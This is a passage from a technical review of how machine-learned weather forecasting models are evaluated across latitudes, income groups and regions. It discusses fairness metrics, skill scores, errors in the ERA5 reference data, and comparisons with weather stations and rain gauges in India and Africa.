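The area south of 60° S is as large as the area north of 60° N, so doubling the error there also adds about 10% to the global error. Doubling the error in a single country adds far less. In Ethiopia, which covers about 0.2% of the globe, it adds 0.3%, and the error would have to grow tenfold to add 10%.

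Errors do not start out equal everywhere, although these figures assume they do. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) ran ten learned models from 30 start dates and split their errors by latitude. They scored the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, about 5.5 km up, which traces the large-scale weather pattern. By day ten, the RMSE against ERA5 was roughly 10–22 m within 20° of the equator, 70–100 m between 20° and 60° latitude, and 100–140 m beyond 60°.

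A rough calculation from the middle of each range shows how little the tropics count. The three bands cover 34%, 52% and 13% of the globe, so the mean squared error is about

$$0.34\times16^2+0.52\times85^2+0.13\times120^2\approx 5{,}800\ \text{m}^2 ,$$

which gives a global RMSE of 76 m, within the 65–89 m that Garg and colleagues report. The tropical band, a third of the Earth's surface, supplies about 1.5% of the squared error. Doubling the tropical error would raise the global RMSE by only 2%, while doubling the polar error would raise it by about 40%. For this variable and lead time, a global score is therefore much more likely to miss a failure in the tropics than one near the poles.

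Surface temperature follows a similar pattern. Decancq, Mortier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* that temperature fluctuates several times more at the poles than in the tropics, so errors outside the tropics dominate a global RMSE.

Earlier evaluations have reported scores by region, but the usual regions are crude. NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines a physics-based core with learned components, was scored on 20 regions from ECMWF's scorecards. The 17 geographic regions among them leave out much of East Africa, Central America and Brazil, and all of the island of New Guinea. Other evaluations omit places on purpose. *Beyond the record* (2026), a study of record-breaking weather, scores only land outside Antarctica.

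### SAFE's split by country and income

*SAFE* (Masi and Balestriero, 2025) introduces a software package that scores forecasts separately by country or territory, by the 23 United Nations subregions, by the World Bank's four income groups, and by land or water. Masi and Balestriero applied it to six learned models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi, NeuralGCM, Spherical CNN, and an early network named after its author, Ryan Keisler. They took forecasts for 2020, up to ten days ahead, from the WeatherBench 2 archive of Rasp and colleagues. They scored the height of the 500 hPa surface and the temperature at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up, against ERA5.

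At a lead time of 12 hours, all of the six models except GraphCast and FuXi had their largest errors in low-income territories for both variables, apart from a near-tie for NeuralGCM on pressure height. By 48 hours, all six had larger errors in richer groups for both variables, and the gap kept growing. Masi and Balestriero describe this as a bias against high-income countries.

Their main measure of unfairness is the difference between the highest and lowest RMSE among the strata. For temperature across the four income groups, it grew as follows:

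| Lead time | GraphCast | NeuralGCM | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.06 K | 0.05 K | 0.06 K |
| 2 days | 0.09 K | 0.08 K | 0.09 K |
| 5 days | 0.69 K | 0.65 K | 0.69 K |
| 7 days | 1.37 K | 1.31 K | 1.16 K |
| 10 days | 2.06 K | 2.07 K | 1.60 K |

The gaps between land and water were much smaller, never above 0.14 K for temperature in any model. Errors were generally smaller over land at first, but by day nine every model except Pangu-Weather had larger temperature errors over land. If sparse observations alone determined the score, the contrast should be clearer, because surface stations are far denser on many continents than at sea. Sparse observations could still affect the score, since satellites observe both land and water and each category mixes calm and changeable climates, which could hide the effect.

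The scores also follow borders only roughly. Masi and Balestriero used a 1.5° grid, whose cells near the equator cover about 28,000 km², slightly more than the area of Rwanda. They count a cell towards every country it touches, because otherwise small countries would have no score. Rwanda's score therefore comes from cells it shares with its neighbours. Any cell that touches land counts as land, so an island's score partly measures forecasts for the surrounding sea.

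Small strata also give noisy estimates. A year of twice-daily forecasts provides about 730 start times, but weather persists from one day to the next, so they amount to far fewer than 730 independent tests. Masi and Balestriero found the same growth in the gaps after removing outlying strata, so a few odd countries did not cause it, but that check does not measure how much the scores would change in another year. One remedy from fairness research is to fit a regression across all groups, so that the estimate for a small group also draws on data from similar groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* reports that this gives reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations.

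### Why poor countries need not get better forecasts

SAFE's comparison by income largely compares climates, because it does not adjust for latitude or variability. Larger errors in rich countries therefore do not show that the models serve those countries worse. Much of the high-income group's area lies in Canada, the United States and other countries outside the tropics, where cold and warm air masses alternate. Many low-income countries lie in tropical Africa, where the temperature changes less from day to day. Even a forecast of the average temperature for the date would have smaller errors there.

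In general, let $X$ stand for everything a model knows when the forecast starts. The expected squared error then splits into two parts:

$$E\big[(f-o)^2\big]=E\big[\mathrm{Var}(o\mid X)\big]+E\big[(f-E[o\mid X])^2\big].$$

The first part is the uncertainty that remains even in the best possible forecast from $X$, and the second is the error due to the model. Even the best possible model would have a larger RMSE in Winnipeg than in Kinshasa at a lead time of several days, because the first part is larger in Winnipeg.

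Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, make the same argument for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a patient will fall ill. Where the groups' data differ, even the best predictor generally performs unequally across them, so checking for equal scores is a poor way to judge whether a model is fair or flawed. They recommend stating why the groups differ and then comparing cases that are alike in the relevant respects. For weather, that would mean comparing rich and poor places with similar latitude, altitude and variability.

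SAFE's measure of unfairness has a related weakness, which affects FuXi's result. At lead times of about a week or more, Masi and Balestriero rank FuXi as the fairest model by a wide margin. But FuXi's forecasts are unusually smooth. Decancq and colleagues found that at 10 to 15 days its temperatures varied 25–75% less than ERA5's over most of the globe.

Smoothing forecasts shrinks the gap in RMSE between climates. At long lead times, a forecast of the local average has an RMSE equal to the local variability $\sigma$, while a realistic forecast unrelated to the actual weather has an RMSE of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. The gap between a place with $\sigma=1$ K and one with $\sigma=4$ K is therefore 3.0 K for the smooth forecast and 4.2 K for the realistic one. The smooth forecast would count as fairer by this measure, though it contains no information about the coming weather.

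The timing in SAFE's results fits this explanation. FuXi uses separate networks for days 0–5, 5–10 and 10–15. At five days, its income gap in temperature error is within 0.001 K of GraphCast's. Twelve hours later, after the switch to the second network, FuXi's gap is 0.06 K smaller than GraphCast's, and the difference then grows. Decancq and colleagues saw a sharp loss of fine detail at the next switch, between days 10 and 11. Neither study tested this explanation directly. A model could also reach a gap of zero by making every country's forecast as bad as the worst one.

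Weak reference data are the other reason for caution, since a learned model may show a small error over low-income Africa partly because it imitates the model behind ERA5. *Forecast Verification*, a guide from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, defines accuracy as the agreement between forecast and truth, and uses observations to represent the truth. CAWCR acknowledges that forecasters mostly ignore errors in those observations, which is safe only when the observation errors are much smaller than the forecast errors.

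The reversal between 12 and 48 hours is hard to interpret because the 12-hour temperature gaps were between 0.05 and 0.08 K across the six models, and regional differences in ERA5's quality could easily produce gaps that small. The ten-day gaps of 1.6 to 2.1 K are much less likely to come from ERA5's errors, and differences in natural variability are a more plausible cause.

### Skill scores

A skill score removes much of the effect of variability by comparing a forecast's error with that of a simple baseline. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines it as the gain in accuracy as a proportion of the total possible gain. The usual baselines are climatology, the long-term average for the place and date, and persistence, which repeats the latest observed weather. For squared error a perfect forecast scores zero, so with climatology as the baseline the proportion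 is

$$\mathrm{SS}=\frac{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{clim}}-\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{clim}}-0}=1-\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{clim}}} .$$

MSE is the mean squared error, the square of the RMSE. A score of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means the forecast is no better than the average for the date, and a negative score means it is worse than that average.

Suppose the temperature in a tropical city typically differs from the average for the date by 1 K, and a forecast there has an RMSE of 0.8 K. In a mid-latitude city, the typical difference is 4 K and the forecast's RMSE is 2 K.

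| | Typical departure | RMSE | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical city | 1 K | 0.8 K | $1-0.64/1=0.36$ |
| Mid-latitude city | 4 K | 2 K | $1-4/16=0.75$ |

The tropical city's forecast has less than half the RMSE of the mid-latitude city's, but its skill score is lower because it removes only 36% of the squared error that would come from always forecasting the local average, compared with 75% in the mid-latitude city. A farmer whose crop fails above 38 °C cares about the error in kelvin, while someone judging how much the model has learned about local weather needs the skill score.

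Scaling the errors does not always reverse the ranking of regions. Decancq and colleagues tested AIFS, ECMWF's learned model, on six heatwaves at lead times of 10 to 15 days. Its RMSE was lower than climatology's by 26% in Vancouver and 23% in London, but by 50% in Bamako and Georgetown. The tropical cities also had smaller errors before scaling.

These were cases of extreme heat, however, when climatology does badly by definition. Across all the affected regions, climatology's RMSE was almost double its usual global value, while AIFS's barely changed. If a forecast's RMSE stays at 2 K while climatology's rises from 2.5 K to 5 K, the skill score rises from 0.36 to 0.84 even though the forecast hasn't improved.

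The baseline must also suit each place. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagine a planet with two islands where the weather is completely unpredictable. Daily temperatures on each island follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean is $+\alpha$ on one island and $-\alpha$ on the other. The forecasts are random draws from each island's own climate, so any sensible score for predicting temperatures above zero should show no skill.

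Hamill and Juras used the average over both islands as the baseline, as forecasters commonly did. The random forecasts then appeared skilful, and more so when the two climates differed more. With $\alpha=1$, the temperature exceeds zero on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one, but the pooled baseline gives 50% for both. A forecast from 100 random draws then gets a skill score of about 0.46 only because it distinguishes the islands. Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each climate separately and averaging the skill scores if a single figure is needed.

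Variation over time creates the same problem. Decancq and colleagues use $R^2$, a version of the skill score whose baseline is a location's mean over the test period. It compensates for the difference between tropical and polar variability, but a forecast can score well on it just by predicting colder nights than days. In their tests over land, climatology was among the best forecasts on both RMSE and $R^2$ at 10 to 15 days. An average for the specific date and hour is a stricter baseline.

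### Gains over a physics-based model

*Whose weather is it?* (Olivetti and Messori, 2025) compares AIFS, a learned model, with a baseline of the kind that learned models are replacing, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast (HRES). It counts a grid point as improved if AIFS has the lower RMSE against ERA5.

*Whose weather is it?* sets two tests of fairness. Under group fairness, improvement must be equally likely in every income group:

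$$P(\text{improved}\mid\text{high income})=P(\text{improved}\mid\text{low income})=P(\text{improved}).$$

The other test, statistical independence, requires that a place's income does not help predict whether its forecast improved, once latitude, longitude, elevation and similar factors are known. Olivetti and Messori checked this with a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of improvement change with GDP and population density. They ran it for two-metre temperature, ten-metre wind, and extremes of heat, cold and wind.

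AIFS beat HRES across most regions and population groups, but it did not fully meet either criterion. On average, it worked best in densely populated, high-income areas. The regression controls for location, which makes this finding more informative than a plain split by income. It still cannot show that income causes the difference, since richer places also differ in vegetation, coastlines and the number of weather stations.

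This finding is compatible with SAFE's. Suppose HRES has an RMSE of 3.0 K and AIFS 2.4 K in a mid-latitude city, while in a tropical city the figures are 1.2 K and 1.1 K. AIFS has a larger error in the mid-latitude city, but it also improves more on HRES there, by 0.6 K against 0.1 K. The mid-latitude city would therefore be at a disadvantage by SAFE's measure, and the tropical city would be if we compared gains instead. Both cities would get the same result on the group-fairness test, because the forecast improved in both.

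Counting improved points also ignores the size of each change. If AIFS lowered the RMSE by 0.01 K at 90% of a country's grid points and raised it by 0.5 K at the rest, the country would count as 90% improved, though its average RMSE would rise by 0.04 K.

Gains also depend on the choice of baseline. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) compares AIFS with a hybrid version of the physics-based IFS, which is steered towards learned forecasts on scales above about 2,000 km. AIFS was ahead by roughly one day of lead time in the tropics but only marginally better elsewhere. Against this baseline, the larger gain was in the region where most low-income countries are, although the study did not split its results by income.

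ECMWF ran a test of its own on AIFS, and found only a weak link with wealth. Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti (2025), in *Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?*, compared AIFS with the IFS control forecast on two-metre temperature in summer 2025. Their reference was ECMWF's operational analysis instead of ERA5. They counted the share of grid points where AIFS had the lower RMSE, first over a whole domain ($r_{\text{all}}$) and then over a selected part of it ($r_{\text{mask}}$), and divided one by the other:

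$$m=\frac{r_{\text{mask}}}{r_{\text{all}}} .$$

If AIFS wins at 70% of all points but only 63% of urban ones, $m$ is 0.9. They used four masks:

- land, where the model's grid cell is more than half land
- flat terrain, below 500 m in the model's smoothed landscape
- high GDP, where the logarithm of GDP per capita exceeds 9, or about $8,100 a year after adjusting for local prices
- urban areas, where towns cover more than 5% of the cell

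AIFS was better at more than half of the grid points in both hemispheres. Terrain mattered most in the northern mid-latitudes, where AIFS did better over flat land. The contrast between land and ocean mattered most in the southern mid-latitudes. The signals for wealth and cities were weaker and seemed to follow the general results over land. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues caution that the masks for wealth and cities cover few grid points and that more days of forecasts would give firmer results.

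This does not refute Olivetti and Messori's finding, because the designs differ. ECMWF analysed only the mid-latitudes, which excludes most of the world's low-income countries. Its factor $m$ compares wealthy areas with the whole domain, including oceans, rather than with poorer land. The GDP threshold is also low enough to count many middle-income countries as wealthy. The two studies also used different references, variables and periods. Together they support the claim that AIFS's gains are uneven, but they do not settle the role of income.

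Ben Bouallègue and colleagues suggest two explanations for the effect of terrain. Low, flat land may supply more of the observations used in data assimilation, or AIFS's coarse grid may represent mountains poorly. The first explanation points to adding stations and the second to using a finer grid, but the terrain mask cannot show which explanation is right. The team plans to add a mask based on the density of observations. That would identify data-sparse regions more directly than income does, since some poor places have good coverage and some rich places, such as northern Canada, have little.

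### What splitting the scores cannot show

A stratified score against ERA5, like a global one, cannot separate the model's errors from ERA5's. Suppose a model's RMSE against ERA5 is 1.0 K in both a rich and a poor country, so it appears equally accurate in both. If ERA5's own error is 0.5 K in the rich country and 2.0 K in the poor one, and the model's departures from ERA5 are independent of those errors, the model's true errors are about 1.1 K and 2.2 K. Dividing the map more finely would not reveal this gap. Neither would a skill score, because its climatology usually comes from ERA5 as well. Pfohl and colleagues argue more generally that when data misrepresent the people or places of interest, one cannot find the resulting errors from the data alone, without outside knowledge of how the bias arose.

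ERA5's errors can also reverse the ranking of two models if only one model shares them, or hide much of a real improvement if neither does. For example, a model with a true RMSE of 1.0 K has a third less error than one with a true RMSE of 1.5 K. Against a reference with an independent error of 2.0 K, the two models score 2.24 K and 2.50 K, and the advantage shrinks to 11%.

In a limited sample, such a small advantage can easily change sign by chance, which pulls the share of improved points towards one half. Part of the smaller benefit that Olivetti and Messori found in poorer areas could therefore come from a noisier reference. But some of AIFS's apparent gains there may come from errors it shares with ERA5.

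Researchers often repeat an evaluation with ECMWF's operational analysis as the reference, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of reference. The effect can be large. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, the version of Google DeepMind's ensemble model GenCast trained only on ERA5 had a large advantage over the IFS ensemble on every measure when ERA5 was the reference. For some thresholds of extreme weather, the models' ranking depended on the reference.

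But agreement between the two references would not prove a score correct. Both come from versions of the IFS and draw on many of the same observations, so they can share errors, especially where observations are few. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) scores models against both, acknowledges that each only approximates the atmosphere, and calls for methods that account for errors in the reference.

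The same limit applies to proposals for fixing unequal scores. Olivetti and Messori suggest giving disadvantaged grid points more weight in training, or penalizing uneven performance, and Masi and Balestriero propose building strata into the training objective. Extra weight should improve the forecasts where ERA5 is accurate. But where ERA5 is wrong, it would push the network harder towards the wrong values, so the regional score would improve while the forecast got worse. Olivetti and Messori also mention transferring resources and skills to poorer countries. If that paid for weather stations, it would improve the starting state of the forecasts and the means of checking them.

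## Comparisons with weather stations and rain gauges in Africa and South Asia

Weather stations and rain gauges measure the weather directly, whereas ERA5 uses a forecasting model to fill in values, so they can reveal errors that a learned model shares with ERA5. In India, learned models had larger errors against stations than against ERA5. In Africa, GraphCast's errors at stations were about twice those typical of Europe. Physics-based forecasts have also long been worse in poor countries. Learned models forecast African rainfall about as well as physics-based models, or slightly better, when researchers correct both in the same way.

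Comparing a gridded forecast with station measurements also adds errors unrelated to the forecast, and these can be as large as the forecast error.

### Matching a gridded forecast to a station

A station is rarely on a grid point, so evaluators either use the forecast at the nearest point or interpolate between the four surrounding ones, giving closer points more weight. Near a coast, some of those points may be over water, where temperatures change less between day and night than on land.

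Temperature also needs a height correction, because a model's terrain is smoother than the real one. Air cools by about 6.5 °C per kilometre of height on average, so a common correction is

$$T_{\text{corrected}} = T_{\text{model}} + 6.5\,(h_{\text{model}}-h_{\text{station}}),$$

with heights in kilometres. For a town at 1,200 m in a grid box whose average height is 1,800 m, this adds 3.9 °C. The true rate varies with the weather. On clear nights cold air collects in valleys, and the correction then makes the forecast for the town too warm.

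Forecasts and observations must also match in time. Many learned models produce values only every six hours, and in India 06 and 12 UTC fall at 11:30 a.m. and 5:30 p.m., on either side of the hottest part of the day. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025) evaluated seven learned models over India in *MAUSAM* and found that AIFS's six-hourly forecasts missed Delhi's peak temperatures by 5 K during the May 2022 heatwave. Rain totals must cover the same hours. If an observer empties a gauge at 03 UTC each day, six-hour totals ending at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC cannot be added up to cover the same 24 hours.

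Representativeness error remains after all these adjustments. Let $f$ be the forecast, $\bar z$ the true average over the grid box and $s$ the station's reading. Then

$$f-s=(f-\bar z)+(\bar z-s).$$

If the forecast's error for the grid-box average and the station's difference from that average are independent and average to zero, their mean squares add. For example, if the forecast error is 1.5 K and the station typically differs from the box average by 1.0 K, the RMSE measured at the station is $\sqrt{1.5^2+1.0^2}\approx1.8$ K. Even a perfect forecast of the box average would have an RMSE of 1.0 K there. The difference between station and box average is usually larger for rain.

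### The controls a station score needs

A learned model's error at a set of stations is hard to interpret unless researchers also score ERA5 and a physics-based forecast at the same stations and times. The invented results below for one-day temperature forecasts show why.

| Learned model | Physics-based forecast | ERA5 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 K | 2.5 K | 2.3 K | ERA5's errors, or a mismatch between grid and station |
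| 2.5 K | 2.5 K | 0.8 K | Both models forecast poorly |
| 2.5 K | 1.5 K | 0.8 K | A fault specific to the learned model |

The learned model has the same score in all three rows, but only the last row points to a problem that learned models introduced. ERA5's score is an imperfect control because ERA5 takes in temperature reports from many stations and so probably fits those stations better than the places between them.

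*Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) matched its cases in this way for rain in the United States. It compared GraphCast with HRRR, a high-resolution physics-based model, over the first 48 hours of forecasts started between January 2022 and August 2024. Every paired comparison used the same stations and observation times, so neither model could score better just because its cases were easier. Matching doesn't remove representativeness error, which is smaller for the model with the finer grid.

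### Seven models at 458 Indian stations

Gupta and colleagues tested NVIDIA's FourCastNet and its successor FourCastNet-SFNO, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora, AIFS and GenCast. They computed the mean absolute error of the models' surface temperature and wind forecasts for 2022 against observations from 458 Indian weather stations, and separately against ERA5 and ECMWF's HRES.

All the models had their largest errors against the stations, 15–45% larger than against ERA5. At a lead time of 15 days, the station errors were about twice as large. Every model except Aurora came closest to ERA5 overall. Aurora, whose training data included HRES and many other model outputs, came closest to HRES. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind had fine-tuned on HRES data, also came closer to HRES beyond one day. The models thus tended to agree best with the kind of data they were trained on.

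Representativeness error could explain the whole 15–45% gap. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, the mean absolute error is a fixed fraction of the RMSE, so the rule for adding squares still applies. Let $E$ be a model's error against ERA5. To raise the error to $1.15E$, an independent mismatch between ERA5 and the stations would have to be

$$\sqrt{1.15^2-1}\;E\approx0.57E,$$

and to raise it to $1.45E$ the mismatch would have to be about $1.05E$. For a model that differs from ERA5 by 1.5 K, that means a mismatch of 0.9 to 1.6 K. An uncorrected height difference of 150 m produces about 1 K by itself. Gupta and colleagues describe no height correction and give no estimate of representativeness error, so the gap could consist of ERA5's errors, representativeness error or both. It also compares two references for the same forecasts, so it cannot show whether learned models do worse than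 physics-based ones at these stations.

The doubling at 15 days is harder to explain. A fixed mismatch matters less as forecast errors grow. With a mismatch of 1.0 K, a forecast error of 1.5 K rises by 20%, but an error of 3.0 K rises by only 5%. There is also a strict limit on the gap, whatever the shape of the errors. With $o$ for the ERA5 value,

$$\overline{|f-s|}\;\le\;\overline{|f-o|}+\overline{|o-s|}.$$

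If the left side is twice the first term on the right, ERA5 must differ from the stations by at least as much as a 15-day forecast differs from ERA5. Problems such as badly matched heights or sheltered wind sensors could cause a difference that large. If ERA5 is closer to the stations than that, the two scores must cover different places or times, as they would if the ERA5 score were averaged over the whole subcontinent. ERA5's error at the 458 stations would help show which explanation is right, but Gupta and colleagues do not report it.

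### Monsoon rain against Indian gauges

For rain, Gupta and colleagues used the India Meteorological Department's gridded record, which draws on up to 6,995 gauges. Its grid boxes are the same size as the models', so the comparison should have less representativeness error. But India covers about 4,600 such boxes, an average of 1.5 gauges per box. Many boxes have one gauge or none, and a value based on a single gauge still behaves partly like a point measurement.

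GraphCast, AIFS and GenCast predicted India's total rainfall well a day ahead, though their totals were slightly too high through the season, possibly because the gauges catch too little rain. The models did less well at the state level. They produced too much light rain and too few days with more than 50 mm, and all three missed the extreme rain in Kerala at the end of July 2022. GraphCast underestimated the heaviest rain most, and AIFS came closest to the gauges.

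The three models' shortage of heavy rain probably comes largely from ERA5, because their rainfall distributions agreed closely with ERA5's. Scoring against ERA5 would therefore have missed much of this failure. Even a model that matched ERA5 exactly would give forecasters too few warnings of days with 100 mm of rain.

The best model depended on the year. In 2024, GraphCast was the most accurate one day ahead in all four regions studied, and AIFS was better at longer lead times. In 2022, GraphCast had the smaller errors at most lead times. Two monsoon seasons are too few to rank models this close in accuracy.

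### GraphCast at African stations

Ciira wa Maina, a data scientist at Dedan Kimathi University of Technology in Kenya, and his team ran GraphCast and compared its forecasts with readings from more than 100 African stations. Russo (2026), in an article for the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS, reports that the errors in temperature and rainfall were about twice as large as those typical of Europe. The article cites a 2025 conference paper by Teofilo Ligawa, Austin Kaburia and wa Maina.

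The rainfall figure is hard to interpret. Tropical rain is heavier and more scattered than European rain, so the error in millimetres could double even if the model were equally skilful in both places. The temperature figure is more surprising, because Masi and Balestriero found that GraphCast's errors against ERA5 were smaller in poorer countries from two days ahead, though for the air about 1.5 km up. If errors near the ground follow the same pattern, much of the excess error at African stations must come from the difference between ERA5 and the stations. A hidden generalization failure could produce this result, but so could poorly matched heights or faulty sensors.

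The comparison with "typical" European errors is also weak, because those errors may come from different seasons, lead times or methods. Russo gives no score for ERA5 or a physics-based forecast at the African stations, so the result could fit any row of the table of controls.

Wa Maina attributes the errors to training on ERA5, which does not always capture local African weather, and proposes fine-tuning GraphCast on regional data. *Towards Affordable Weather Forecasting in South Africa* takes the same approach with Aurora, after finding that it performed worse over South Africa than over Europe and the United States. Fine-tuning on station data would probably help local users. But it could lower the error just by correcting for a height difference, such as a station sitting 300 m below the model's terrain, so an improvement would not prove that the original model had misjudged the weather.

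### A gap older than learned models

Some of the difference between Africa and Europe almost certainly predates GraphCast. Linsenmeier and Shrader (2023) examined physics-based temperature forecasts since 1985 in *Global inequalities in weather forecasts*. On average, a seven-day forecast in a high-income country was more accurate than a one-day forecast in a low-income country. Accuracy improved steadily, with the largest gains in the 1990s, but the gap between rich and poor countries persisted.

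This seems to contradict Masi and Balestriero's finding that learned models have larger errors in rich countries. Both results can be true, because forecasts for a place can have small errors in kelvin but still have a low skill score. Errors measured against stations can also rank countries differently from errors measured against ERA5.

The revised abstract of *Global inequalities in weather forecasts* attributes the gap both to weather that is inherently harder to predict in some regions and to weaker observing networks in poorer countries. These countries have fewer land stations and weather balloons, and the ones they have report less often. Our World in Data's *Weather forecasts have become much more accurate* adds that low-income countries spend 15 to 20 times less per person on weather and climate information than high-income countries, although they spend a larger share of their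 GDP on it.

Learned models inherit both problems, because they start from an analysis built on the same observations. To find what they add, one can compare the gap in learned forecasts with the gap in physics-based ones. Let $E_L$ and $E_P$ be the errors of a learned and a physics-based model at comparable stations. The change in the gap is

$$G=\frac{E_L^{\text{poor}}/E_L^{\text{rich}}}{E_P^{\text{poor}}/E_P^{\text{rich}}}.$$

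Suppose the learned model has errors of 2.0 K at African stations and 1.0 K at European ones, while the physics-based model has errors of 2.2 K and 1.2 K. The learned model's error is twice as large in Africa as in Europe, and the physics-based model's is 1.83 times as large, so $G$ is about 1.09 and nearly all of the gap is inherited. The learned model's error is 17% lower than the physics-based model's in Europe, but only 9% lower in Africa.

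The African GraphCast test gives an approximate numerator for this fraction but no denominator. Mozaffari and colleagues cite Olivetti and Messori's results for AIFS as evidence that the old inequality continues in learned models. Those results suggest that $G$ is above 1, but they come from scores against ERA5. Estimating $G$ directly would require scoring both kinds of model at stations on both continents.

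### Rainfall forecasts corrected in the same way

Two recent studies compare learned and physics-based rainfall forecasts over Africa directly. Both use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far a forecast's probabilities were from what happened:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1[x\ge y]\big)^2\,dx .$$

Here $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the rainfall is at most $x$, $y$ is the amount that fell, and the bracketed term is 1 when $x\ge y$ and 0 otherwise. A lower CRPS is better. For a forecast that gives a single amount instead of probabilities, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

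This gives probability forecasts an advantage. Suppose a place has a 30% chance of 10 mm of rain and is otherwise dry. The best single forecast is zero, with an average score of 3.0 mm. A forecast that gives the correct 30% chance scores 2.1 mm, although neither identifies which days will be wet.

Cooper, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa*, found that FuXi, GraphCast and GenCast performed poorly without correction. They note that ERA5, on which all three were trained, matches measured rain poorly in the tropics. The physics-based IFS ensemble was also weak, becoming worse than climatology after two to three days for daily totals and in less than a day for six-hour totals. FuXi and GraphCast did better than a single member of the IFS ensemble but worse than the ensemble's median. GenCast, though also trained on ERA5, scored marginally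 better than the whole IFS ensemble.

Cooper and colleagues then corrected the forecasts using IMERG, the satellite product adjusted with gauges. One method, isotonic distributional regression (IDR), uses past cases to estimate how much rain follows a given forecast. If 60 of 100 past forecasts of 5 mm preceded a dry day, IDR gives roughly a 60% chance of no rain the next time the forecast is 5 mm. It assumes only that a higher forecast never lowers the chance of rain exceeding any given amount. The other method, cGAN, is a neural network that takes several variables from the IFS and generates many possible rainfall maps.

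After correction, the IFS, FuXi and GraphCast all beat climatology on average out to seven days, with similar scores. The learned models' uncorrected forecasts therefore contained useful information about when rain was more likely, but their amounts were wrong and they gave no probabilities.

GraphCast with IDR had a slight lead when averaged over the whole area. Most of that lead came from the Congo rainforest, Sudan and South Sudan, and possibly the Indian Ocean, where results varied between years. The IFS with cGAN did better in the highly populated areas of Kenya, Ethiopia, Eritrea and Uganda, so weighting the score by population instead of area could favour a different system.

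In *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to the whole continent by applying IDR to GraphCast, GenCast, the IFS ensemble and FGN, a newer ensemble model from Google DeepMind. They fitted IDR on some years between 2020 and 2025 and scored the corrected forecasts on others. As references, they used three datasets that combine satellite and gauge measurements: IMERG, CHIRPS and NOAA's RFEv2.

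In wet areas, the learned models beat the IFS when scored against each of the three references. Their CRPS advantage was about 0.17 mm a day against IMERG and half that against the other two. On a map of skill scores, the median gain was around 5%, but this includes only the grid cells where the difference was statistically significant, so the gain at a typical African location is probably smaller.

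The gains varied widely by place and season. Between June and September, they exceeded 15% around Cameroon and Gabon for forecasts a day ahead, then fell to 2–5% at longer lead times. In eastern and southern Africa, they reached 7–10% in the other seasons. Above 2,000 m, the models performed about equally when compared with IMERG, but the IFS was slightly ahead against RFEv2 for most of the first week. Nath and colleagues suggest this is because the IFS's finer grid represents mountains better.

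The rainfall datasets gave conflicting results in dry areas. Every model scored worse than climatology against CHIRPS, with GraphCast the least bad, but there was almost no difference between models against IMERG or RFEv2. Nath and colleagues suspect a fault in CHIRPS, which sets rainfall to zero wherever its long-term average is zero, so a model that confidently predicts no rain scores better. But models also tend to produce too much drizzle, which could explain the poor scores too, and they conclude that only station data could distinguish between the two explanations.

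Neither study scores forecasts at individual gauges. Cooper and colleagues also use IMERG both to correct their forecasts and to test them. At the 117 East African stations discussed earlier, IMERG recorded only 75% as much rain as the gauges did. A forecast corrected towards IMERG would leave out much of the rain that IMERG misses, and this would improve its score when tested against IMERG.

### Monsoon forecasts for farmers

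Many Indian farmers plant when the monsoon arrives, but most public forecasts of its onset cover only Kerala, at the country's southern tip. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) used rain gauge data to test six learned models on the date of local onset across India. The benchmark found skilful forecasts and guided the choice of two models for a project led by India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare. In 2025 the project sent probabilistic onset forecasts to 38 million farmers, the largest use of learned forecasts in these regions so far.

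*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026), from the same collaboration, used models from Google and ECMWF and 125 years of Indian gauge records. A record that long, which is unusual among the regions discussed here, lets researchers work out the normal range of onset dates for each place and test whether a model improves on it.

Onset is also easier to predict than daily rain. It depends on a shift in the large-scale winds and on rain over many days, so a storm that misses one gauge matters less. A model that underestimates a 100 mm downpour can still predict the right week for planting, so the onset results are compatible with those of Gupta and colleagues.

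The number of farmers reached measures the project's scale, not the accuracy of its forecasts. Each place has one onset a year, and neighbouring places tend to have theirs at about the same time, so a single season provides only a few independent tests. Choosing the best two of six models on past seasons can also make them look more accurate than they will be in future, especially if their training data included those seasons.

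National weather services in East Africa have routinely used a version of the cGAN system, which applies a learned correction to a physics-based forecast, for three years. It produces 1,000 possible rainfall maps for each of seven lead times in under 30 minutes on a standard desktop computer. The correction depends on a steady supply of reference data. AIFS became operational in 2025, and the version of IMERG that Cooper and colleagues used ended that October, so the two overlap too briefly to train a correction for AIFS.

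Other projects rely on global benchmarks instead of local tests. *Closing Africa's Early Warning Gap* (2026) describes a low-cost warning system and claims "best-in-class accuracy" for it because GraphCast and GenCast have outperformed ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. The system starts from American GFS data, and the paper acknowledges that the forecasts depend on the quality of that data and may be worse in unfamiliar climates. Global scores for pressure, wind and temperature do not show how well such a system predicts a flood in Malawi.

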